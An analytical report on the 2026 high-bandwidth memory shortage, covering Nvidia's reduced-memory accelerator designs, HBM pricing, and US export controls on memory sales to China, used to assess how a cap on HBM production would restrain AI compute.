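In 2026, AI companies wanted more HBM than SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could make. Although no government had planned the shortage, it limited HBM much as a volume cap would. Nvidia responded by testing accelerators with less memory. If it sells them, the same quantity of HBM will equip more accelerators, so a volume cap would restrain AI compute less than its size suggests.

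### How the shortage developed

In late 2025 cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and stocked up on DDR5 for them. TrendForce reported in December that DDR5 had become so profitable that some makers had moved capacity to it from HBM. The two shortages made each other worse, because HBM orders were also crowding out ordinary DRAM (TrendForce, *HBM Market Outlook*, 2026).

Makers sold their HBM well in advance. Micron's 2026 output had already sold out (Hart, 2026, *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*). In August, the investment bank Cantor heard at FMS, a memory trade show in California, that the HBM planned for 2027 had sold out too (박, 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). On 28 October, SK Hynix told investors that it had agreed 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*).

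Large customers also signed longer contracts. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 of them, typically for five years, at prices that follow the market within an agreed range, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). The contracts include deposits to guarantee that customers buy the memory. Customers may also help pay for factories. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly discussing US memory chip manufacturing with Intel* lists a joint venture with AI cloud companies among the options under discussion.

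SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Samsung also expects the shortage to last for years (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Both companies have an interest in these forecasts, since customers who believe them are more likely to sign five-year contracts. TrendForce, which sells no memory, also forecasts tight supply, but its forecast extends only to 2027.

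### HBM prices for 2027

HBM prices rose later than other memory prices because makers set them once a year. Talks over 2027 supply began in the second quarter of 2026, and by July memory industry sources expected prices to more than double (Han 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027*). The table gives prices per gigabit.

| Product | 2026 | 2027 (forecast or reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all HBM | $1.74 | $3.84 |
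| HBM3E | about $1.50 | $2.30–2.50 |
| HBM4 from SK Hynix | about $1.94 (to Nvidia) | just over $3 to $5 |
| HBM4 from Samsung | – | about $4 to just under $5 |
| HBM4E | – | over $5 |

The averages and the 2027 figures for HBM3E and HBM4E are TrendForce forecasts cited in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026). Reports of SK Hynix's HBM4 prices conflict. Cantor heard in August that SK Hynix had set prices of $4 for Nvidia, $4.50 for Broadcom and $5 for AMD. In October, 권 reported that the company was renegotiating with some customers and had raised some of its lower prices to just over $3. SK Hynix has not published the final prices.

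凤凰网's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026) attributes part of the 121% rise in TrendForce's forecast of the average price to customers moving from HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4, so individual products will not necessarily cost 121% more. TrendForce (2026) also cites lower forecasts from the bank UBS, which expects the average to rise by about 79%, and from analysts who expect contract prices to rise by more than 50%.

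These prices give Nvidia a reason to use less memory. At SK Hynix's 2026 price, the 288 GB on a Rubin accelerator costs about $4,500. At $4 per gigabit, it would cost about $9,200, and 192 GB would cost about $6,100. Nvidia can pass some of the increase on to customers, and it reportedly plans to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027.

### What Nvidia has changed

Nvidia cut Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s in the final specifications but kept the 288 GB of HBM4 and the peak arithmetic rate unchanged, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). Nvidia made the change in September by editing its product pages, without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026).

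Nvidia cut more from the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight accelerators. Its total memory falls from 2.3 TB to 2 TB and its bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB/s. Judging from these totals, Nvidia may have dropped one of the eight memory stacks on each accelerator, because seven stacks each would give the server 2.0 TB and about 134 TB/s.

Rubin's lower bandwidth has more to do with the memory's quality than its quantity. Windows Report noted that memory makers had struggled to reach Nvidia's target speed. A lower target presumably lets Nvidia accept stacks that would have failed at the higher speed, so it gets more usable stacks but 13% less bandwidth on each accelerator.

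The other changes are less certain:

| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| Rubin bandwidth cut to 19.2 TB/s, with 288 GB and peak compute unchanged | Nvidia's published specifications |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 memory cut to 2 TB | Nvidia's published specifications |
| Memory of the Vera processor halved | Market researcher's report |
| More 8-high HBM4 for Vera Rubin systems | Trade press report |
| Rubin Ultra tested with 192 GB and 256 GB | Three unnamed people with direct knowledge |
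| Rubin Ultra moving to 8-high stacks | Trade press report |

TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports the cut to the Vera processor's memory and attributes it to a shortage of low-power DRAM. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 54 TB of this memory in a rack of 72 accelerators, and halving it would leave 27 TB. A cap would then free about 1,250 GB of ordinary memory for each accelerator it kept from being built, instead of the 1,600 GB estimated earlier.

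In August Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to make 8-high stacks a larger part of the HBM4 they supply for Vera Rubin. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, mentions heat and packaging yields as reasons in addition to scarce memory. Shorter stacks are better for both, so Nvidia might have wanted some of them even without a shortage.

### The options for Rubin Ultra

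Nvidia originally announced Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, with four compute dies, 16 stacks of HBM4E and 1 TB of memory. In August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions, some with less memory, partly because it might not be able to buy enough for the original design. The tested versions included some with 192 GB and 256 GB, some with fewer than 16 stacks, and some with HBM4 instead of HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Even the 256 GB version would have less memory than the Rubin accelerators already on sale.

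TrendForce lists four kinds of stack that Nvidia was considering. The next table shows what eight stacks of each kind would provide, assuming 3 GB dies for HBM4, 4 GB dies for HBM4E and TrendForce's speed estimates.

| Stack | DRAM dies | Capacity | Speed per line | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-high HBM4E | 96 | 384 GB | 14–16 Gb/s | 29–33 TB/s |
| 8-high HBM4E | 64 | 256 GB | 14–16 Gb/s | 29–33 TB/s |
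| 12-high HBM4 | 96 | 288 GB | 11–12 Gb/s | 23–25 TB/s |
| 8-high HBM4 | 64 | 192 GB | 11–12 Gb/s | 23–25 TB/s |

The two 8-high rows match the capacities Nvidia reportedly tested, which suggests the test versions had eight stacks. TrendForce says Nvidia cares most about speed, then about the number of accelerators it can ship. TrendForce therefore expects any cut to be in the number of layers.

Nvidia had still not announced a final specification for Rubin Ultra in late October. In August, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reported that the company had not settled the design or the price, and could adjust both until the launch to suit memory supply, costs and demand. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was moving towards 8-high stacks. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start volume shipments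 of 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to the more recent *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). Nvidia could put these stacks in Rubin, Rubin Ultra or both.

Peak compute is unchanged for Rubin, but not necessarily for the smaller versions of Rubin Ultra. If Nvidia kept all four compute dies, a 192 GB version would have 48 GB per compute die, a third of what Rubin has. If it kept two, as in Rubin, each would have 96 GB.

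### How shorter stacks equip more accelerators

Suppose a memory maker has 96 good DRAM dies of 3 GB each. It can stack them twelve or eight high, and Nvidia can put eight stacks of either kind on an accelerator with Rubin's arithmetic rate and stack speed.

| | 12-high | 8-high |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks from 96 dies | 8 | 12 |
| Accelerators equipped | 1 | 1.5 |
| Memory per accelerator | 288 GB | 192 GB |
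| Total memory | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Total bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 28.8 TB/s |
| Total peak compute | 35 PFLOP/s | 52.5 PFLOP/s |

With 8-high stacks instead of 12-high ones, the same total memory could equip 50% more accelerators, raising total bandwidth and peak compute by half. Memory makers could therefore comply with a cap counted in bits while Nvidia shipped 50% more accelerators. The gain would be slightly larger in practice because shorter stacks fail less often. If 99% of bonds succeed, the increase would be 56%.

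To build the extra accelerators, Nvidia would also need 50% more base dies, compute dies and packaging capacity, and TSMC's 3 nm wafers were already scarce in 2026. If there were only enough wafers for 20% more accelerators, Nvidia could still use the same amount of memory by giving half of its accelerators 12-high stacks and the other half 8-high stacks. A cap on bits would be least effective when memory was the only scarce part.

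Usable compute would not always rise by half. Pretraining would gain nearly the full 50%, but generating text also takes memory for users' KV caches. The earlier formula for output per chip gives the change in total output when 8-high stacks replace 12-high ones:

new output ÷ old output = 1.5 × (1 − *W* ÷ (*N* × 192)) ÷ (1 − *W* ÷ (*N* × 288))

Here *W* is the size of the model in GB and *N* is the number of accelerators that share one copy. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters takes up 500 GB.

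| Accelerators sharing one copy | Change in total text output |
|---|---|
| 4 | −8% |
| 8 | +29% |
| 16 | +41% |
| 72 (one rack) | +48% |

Output falls only when the model takes up more than about 115 GB on each accelerator. As with other limits on capacity, small operators would fare worst, while the big AI companies would get almost all the benefit of the extra accelerators.

Designers could go further by using four-layer stacks, which makers sold in the HBM2 generation. The same 96 dies would then equip three accelerators with 96 GB each. Total peak compute would triple, but each accelerator would have memory for far fewer users.

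Like Nvidia, several cloud companies are evaluating lower HBM capacities for their own AI chips, according to TrendForce. It also reports that cloud companies and server makers had already reduced the ordinary memory in their servers in the first half of 2026.

### Whether the shortage held back shipments

There is no firm evidence that scarce HBM delayed Rubin. According to *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026), SK Hynix's volume production of HBM4 slipped to the third quarter of 2026, and volume shipments of Vera Rubin systems began in August. The timing would fit a delay caused by memory, but new accelerators need many other new parts. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Nvidia has since said that production is ramping up and that racks are running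 at five cloud companies. Peterson, writing in November for a company that rents out accelerators, describes Rubin systems as available but scarce.

The reported delay to Rubin Ultra is harder to judge. SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the rack Nvidia designed for it, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not say whether the delay was real. Even if it was, the rack itself may have been the cause, rather than the memory shortage.

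Scarce memory could also reduce the number of accelerators shipped without delaying any particular model. Cantor heard that Nvidia preferred 8-high stacks so that it could keep shipments at about 15 million GPUs. If that figure counts whole accelerators and not individual compute dies, they would need about 35 billion gigabits of HBM at 288 GB each, or 23 billion at 192 GB each. The larger amount is about equal to global HBM demand in 2026, as estimated earlier from Chiam and colleagues' figures. Nvidia may therefore be accepting less memory per GPU to maintain shipments, though Cantor's account rests on conversations at a trade show.

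The supply of HBM is still growing quickly. TrendForce forecasts that makers will ship 50–60% more bits of HBM in 2027, but that this will not keep pace with demand. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) expects total DRAM bits to grow by 24%, and HBM's share of them should rise from an average of about 8.5% in 2026 to 11% in 2027. Together, these figures also imply about 60% more HBM.

Most of the growth would come from Samsung. According to Counterpoint figures that 권 cites, Samsung's share of HBM shipments will rise from 32% in 2026 to 40% in 2027, while SK Hynix's will fall from 47% to 39%. If total shipments grew by 55%, Samsung's shipments would nearly double and SK Hynix's would grow by about 29%.

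The next table shows how many accelerators a 55% increase in bits could equip and how much bandwidth they would have. It compares both with past trends estimated from Epoch AI's data.

| Change in design | Growth in accelerators | Growth in total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55-fold | 1.55-fold |
| 8-high stacks replace 12-high | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Rubin's HBM4 replaces HBM3E | 1.55-fold | 3.7-fold |
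| Both | 2.3-fold | 5.6-fold |
| *Past yearly trend* | *2.65-fold* | *4.1-fold* |

With both changes, bandwidth could grow faster than its past trend despite the shortage. The figures are upper limits for 2027, because part of the HBM sold in 2026 was already HBM4, 8-high shipments to Nvidia would start only in the second quarter, and logic wafers or packaging might run out first. Still, a shortage that looks severe in gigabytes may barely slow bandwidth growth in a year when customers are also moving to a faster generation.

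### Why a legal cap would work differently

High prices encourage memory makers to build more plants. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, according to *SK Hynix says memory shortage will last through 2030* (Ganglani, 2026). It expects its M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of the year and the first part of its Yongin site to be fully operational in 2027. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June the company brought the Yongin timetable forward by 12 years and announced 1,100 trillion won of spending across three South Korean sites over the coming decades. SK Hynix warned that even this would not meet projected demand.

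A lack of money is unlikely to stop the memory makers from expanding. In *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), TechInsights forecasts that the three companies will have about $1.3 trillion left over from their DRAM business between 2026 and 2028, after paying for investment. A shortage of equipment might hold them back for a while. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on wafers, plans to raise its capacity by 30% in both 2027 and 2028, or 69% in total. That may still not meet demand, according to *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (Nam, 2026).

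Under a legal cap, prices would rise too, but makers could not respond by producing more HBM. TrendForce's forecasts of price and volume imply that HBM revenue will be about 3.4 times as high in 2027 as in 2026. During a shortage, makers can spend much of that extra money on new HBM lines. Under a cap, they would have to spend it elsewhere, perhaps on ordinary memory or on products that do the same job as HBM but don't meet its legal definition.

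A strict cap would also leave a much larger gap between supply and demand. Some of the people Cantor met at FMS thought that demand for memory was growing 5 to 10 percentage points faster than supply. If this were true of HBM, and makers had met all demand in 2026, raising output by 55% would let them meet 94–97% of demand in 2027. If a cap held output at its 2026 level, they would meet just over 60%. Nvidia's response to the shortage therefore shows how a designer copes with a fairly small shortfall. A larger one might exhaust the easy savings and force designers to build fewer accelerators.

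Companies' responses to a cap would also depend on how long they expected it to last. Nvidia can switch from 12-high to 8-high stacks without designing a new processor, and can switch back when memory becomes cheaper. A permanent cap would justify slower and more expensive changes, such as new processors designed to need less HBM. The shortage is too recent to show how well such changes would work.

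The 2026 shortage affects all kinds of DRAM, whereas a cap on HBM would leave memory makers with more wafers for the other kinds. Nvidia might then not need to halve the memory of its Vera processors, and AI companies could move more of their data from HBM into cheaper memory nearby.

Finally, falling demand could end the shortage. In October SK Hynix's shares were more than 50% below their mid-year peak, which Ganglani attributes to fears that AI spending will slow. Hsiao (2026) reports in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* that memory companies have discussed financially supporting their AI customers to protect future orders. If AI spending fell far enough, a cap set at the 2026 level would not restrict output until spending recovered.

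## US controls on memory sales to China: a deliberate limit in practice

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed controls on HBM sales to China in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The controls were aimed at Chinese companies that designed their own AI chips but imported the memory. HBM became scarce in China, and by 2026 Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, was probably fitting about half of its new chips with slower memory. But Chinese companies had months to stock up before the rule took effect, and they have kept some access to foreign AI chips.

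### What the rule covers

The rule defines controlled memory by its bandwidth per unit of area:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package (GB/s) ÷ its area (mm²)

Exporters need a licence to ship memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refuses if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in one of these places. The rule also covers memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make abroad with American technology.

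The bureau based the limit on bandwidth density rather than bandwidth so that designers could not avoid it by using more, smaller stacks. Any DRAM above the limit is controlled, whatever its product name and whether or not it follows a JEDEC standard.

Exporters can ship stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre without a licence only if they sell directly to the company that designed the chip and ship directly to the packaging plant. Unless an American or allied company runs that plant, the finished chips must return to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1% and the exporter cannot explain the gap, it must report the discrepancy within 60 days.

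The next table applies both limits to the bandwidths given earlier. It assumes each stack has an area of 100–125 mm², the range of die sizes that The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* uses for its estimates.

| Stack | Bandwidth | GB/s per mm² | Needs a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 GB/s | 2.0–2.6 | Yes, unless it meets the conditions |
| HBM2E | 460 GB/s | 3.7–4.6 | Yes |
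| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 6.6–8.2 | Yes |
| HBM4 (Samsung) | 3,300 GB/s | 26–33 | Yes |

According to the bureau, every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the lower limit. The rule therefore came close to banning all sales of separate stacks to Chinese companies, rather than freezing them at a particular generation.

HBM that already shares a package with a processor is exempt if processing is the package's main function. A base die does not count as a processor for this purpose. The bureau reasoned that its existing limits on AI processors would cover such packages. But those limits depend on the processor's arithmetic performance, so HBM packaged with a weak processor could enter China without a licence.

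The rule is also meant to stop China from making HBM itself. It controls the etching machines that cut the holes for TSVs and those that later expose the TSVs. The hole-cutting machines need a licence if they can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. The bureau chose these figures because mass production needs that speed and evenness. A slightly slower machine would fall outside the definition.

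Finally, the bureau changed its definition of an advanced DRAM chip, which determines which memory plants face the strictest limits on equipment. The old definition covered dies with small features (a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less), so makers could stack older dies into a much denser product and stay within the limit. The new definition covers any memory above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, and a stack's density is its total capacity divided by its footprint. SK Hynix's HBM3 dies hold 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so a stack of two exceeds the threshold.

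### Stockpiling before the deadline

US officials had signalled for nine months that controls on HBM were coming, according to AI Frontiers. The bureau announced the rule on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance with the HBM controls until 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks in all, 7 million of them during that last month. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Samsung was eager to sell because it had won little business from Western accelerator designers.

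Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips if none go to waste. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its finished packages worked:

13 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 × 0.8 ≈ 1.0 million chips

Huawei could therefore keep expanding after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the stockpile left at the start of 2026 was enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, and expects Huawei to use it up that year.

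### How scarce memory affected Huawei

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues judged that HBM had replaced processor dies as the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. They calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascend chips in 2025 instead of 805,000. For 2026 they estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs if memory were plentiful, but about 300,000 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM. They also cited trade talks in which Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to the machines that print advanced chips.

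Huawei seems to have done much better in 2026 than that forecast implied, largely by using other memory. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips:

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

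The total matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. An earlier Bloomberg report, cited in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, gave a lower figure, about 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend products. At two dies per chip, those dies would make at most 800,000 chips.

The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor dies, but the 950PR has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the 950DT has 4 TB/s. When bandwidth is the limit, the 950PR should therefore generate text at about 40% of the 950DT's speed. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, where bandwidth matters least, and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which will do most of the decoding.

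Epoch AI estimates that, even with the substitutes, Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. It measures this in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak arithmetic rate with that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million.

If Huawei had used only Chinese HBM, the gap would have been nearly 200-fold. Epoch AI divides this into two factors:

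73 (usable HBM) × 2.7 (computing power per GB of HBM) ≈ 197

On a logarithmic scale, the shortage of HBM accounts for about four fifths of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. But Huawei would not have had Nvidia's supply even without the controls, so it is better to compare Huawei's output with what it could have made if it had been free to import memory. The only direct estimate of that is Patel and colleagues' figure of 5 million, which depends on how quickly the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could expand.

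SMIC might have struggled to supply that many processors. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. SMIC also gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC. Until 2025, Huawei relied heavily on 2.9 million dies that it had obtained from TSMC in violation of other US controls. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the limit through 2028 and treats its forecasts as upper bounds in case processors or packaging run short first.

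Prices support the view that HBM was very scarce in 2026. Chinese chip companies typically paid several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market, according to Reuters reporting cited in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Its 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, but the 950PR probably contains no HBM, so this increase probably had other causes, such as strong demand for any AI chip or the general rise in memory prices.

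### China's own HBM

Estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026 differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers expected about 7 million from all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. It calls these dies, but its calculation works only if they are stacks:

7 million × 0.7 (share of packages that work) ÷ 8 ≈ 610,000 chips

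Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei implies a much smaller supply. The version of the 950DT that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 has four memory stacks, so 240,000 working chips contain just under 1 million stacks. Including failed packages and the quarter of CXMT's output that Epoch assigns to other customers would raise the total, but leave it far below 7 million.

CXMT's technology has advanced faster than its output. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that it planned to start full production even though as few as 20% of the chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix,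 and says production was due to begin within two months. At those yields, CXMT has to process 2.3 to 3.5 times as much silicon as SK Hynix to make the same number of good chips. The shortage in China probably makes this worthwhile, because customers there have few legal alternatives.

Huawei says it has developed two kinds of HBM, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. It has not said who makes them or how. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, because pictures of the 950PR seem to show memory too far from the processor to be HBM. HiZQ seems more likely to be true HBM. The full 950DT has 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth from four stacks, or 36 GB and 1 TB/s each, which puts HiZQ between HBM3 and HBM3E in speed. A 96 GB version has the same bandwidth, and Epoch suspects it uses 8-high stacks because CXMT finds them easier to make than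 12-high ones.

The shortage should ease over the next few years. SemiAnalysis, the firm Patel works for, estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. It expects 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures to compare Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
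|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | nearly 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

By 2028 Huawei's weak processors would limit it nearly as much as its lack of memory, so HBM may be the main limit for only two or three years after the stockpile runs out. Epoch AI still does not expect Huawei to catch up soon. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 600,000 Chinese wafers a month going into HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s a year, or 12–18% of Epoch's median estimate for Nvidia's output in 2028.

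### How companies got around the rule

AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese companies apparently exploited the exemption for packaged memory almost immediately, in late 2024 and early 2025, by attaching Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors. The packages looked legal to export, and the buyers could remove the memory once it reached China. Patel and colleagues believe the scheme ended after they exposed it, because the revenue of the companies they suspected returned to normal.

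Other smuggling may have continued. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM supplied about 150,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026. It treats unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as a sign of HBM sales to China and converts it to memory at $15 per GB. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative, since the extra revenue could have come from legal sales.

The controls on equipment had larger gaps. The United States claimed authority over almost any foreign chipmaking machine that contained even one chip made with American technology, but it exempted exporters in allied countries with their own export controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Patel and colleagues report that these countries often adopt matching restrictions six months late or not at all. Epoch AI lists TSV etching machines from the American company Lam Research as controlled and those from its Japanese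 competitor Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. CXMT can therefore buy one of the most important kinds of machine for making HBM from Japan.

CXMT also stockpiled equipment, and may have enough to expand its HBM production through 2026 or 2027. The United States did not put CXMT on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American firms cannot supply without a licence. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China. US officials reportedly considered adding it to the list in 2025, but seem to have dropped the idea during trade talks.

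Listing CXMT might not be enough by itself, because Chinese packaging companies such as JCET are developing the TSV and stacking steps and could do that work on CXMT's wafers. The controls also do not cover hybrid bonding machines. According to Patel and colleagues, restrictions on ordinary bonding machines have had little effect because older machines can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost.

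### The H200 decision

In January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell China finished accelerators that contain HBM. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider licence applications for some of these chips case by case, where they would previously have presumed refusal. To qualify, a chip must have:

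- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s
- total processing performance below 21,000 (the peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number)

Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, with 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a score of about 15,800. The newer B300 does not, since its bandwidth is 8,000 GB/s. The bandwidth condition limits memory bandwidth directly, but it applies to the whole accelerator, so designers can meet it by using fewer or slower stacks.

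The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or divert chipmaking capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

A day before the rule took effect, John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned the Commerce Secretary that the memory shortage might make the first condition impossible to meet. The H200 uses HBM3E, the same type of memory as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. At 141 GB each, 2 million H200s would contain 282 million GB of HBM, enough for almost a million B300s.

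An order of that size would also have undone much of the effect of the 2024 controls. Two million H200s have more than twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for all of Huawei's 2026 output. But the rule would have allowed the order only if Nvidia had shipped at least 4 million H200s to American customers, and Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025. The orders may have led to few sales anyway, since Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

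### What a worldwide cap would have in common with the controls

Advance warning would be a problem for a worldwide cap too, because several governments would have to negotiate it, probably in public, and that could easily take longer than nine months. However, stockpiling on the same relative scale would be much harder. China's 13 million stacks, at 16 GB each, held about 208 million GB. This supplied Huawei for more than a year but would last the whole world only about two and a half weeks at the 2026 demand estimated earlier. Samsung was also able to sell China older stacks that few other customers wanted, whereas makers in 2026 had no such surplus. A large stockpile would therefore have to come from extra production or from chips that customers went without.

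Chipmakers would also switch to slower memory under a production cap. Huawei was mass-producing a chip that used it in early 2026, little more than a year after the controls took effect. Nvidia and Google have better processors and suppliers, and could probably do the same if a cap gave them enough reason. The controls' exemption for packaged memory would matter less, because a cap would count each stack when it was made, wherever it went afterwards.

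The controls are a poor guide to how much a cap would slow AI development as a whole, because they did not limit production. When the rule came out, The Next Platform expected the memory denied to China to go to Nvidia, AMD and other designers. Chinese AI companies could also rent accelerators abroad. According to Patel and colleagues, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Oracle and Google, and trained its Seed models in an American data centre. Under a worldwide cap, ByteDance could still rent chips, but would compete with everyone else for a limited supply.

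The politics of a worldwide cap would also differ from those of the 2024 controls. The United States imposed the controls to hold back a rival, and its own chip designers gained from the extra memory. A worldwide cap would restrict Micron and Nvidia along with everyone else, and would require South Korea to limit one of its most profitable exports. China would have to limit CXMT just as the company was beginning to replace imports. The export controls have made that limit harder to negotiate by giving China a strong reason to build an HBM industry that other governments cannot cut off.

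## Existing products that need little or no high-bandwidth memory

Huawei's 950PR is one of several AI chips that use no HBM. Others use graphics memory or keep their data on the processor itself. Memory makers are also developing stacks of flash fast enough to sit beside a processor. Under a cap, designers would consider all of these, along with the shorter HBM stacks that Wang reported Nvidia may use in Rubin Ultra.

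The table compares four products that need little or no high-bandwidth memory with Nvidia's Rubin. The last column gives each chip's break-even point in the roofline model. Chips with a high break-even point suit prefill and pretraining, and chips with a low one suit decode. The peak rates are for different number formats, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Product | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Peak rate | Break-even (operations per byte) |
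|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 35 PFLOP/s (4-bit) | 1,820 |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX (2025 design) | GDDR7 | 128 GB | 2 TB/s | 20 PFLOP/s (4-bit) | 10,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | probably similar to LPDDR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 PFLOP/s (4-bit) | 1,250 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 1.2 PFLOP/s (8-bit) | 8 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 125 PFLOP/s (16-bit) | 6 |

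### Graphics memory

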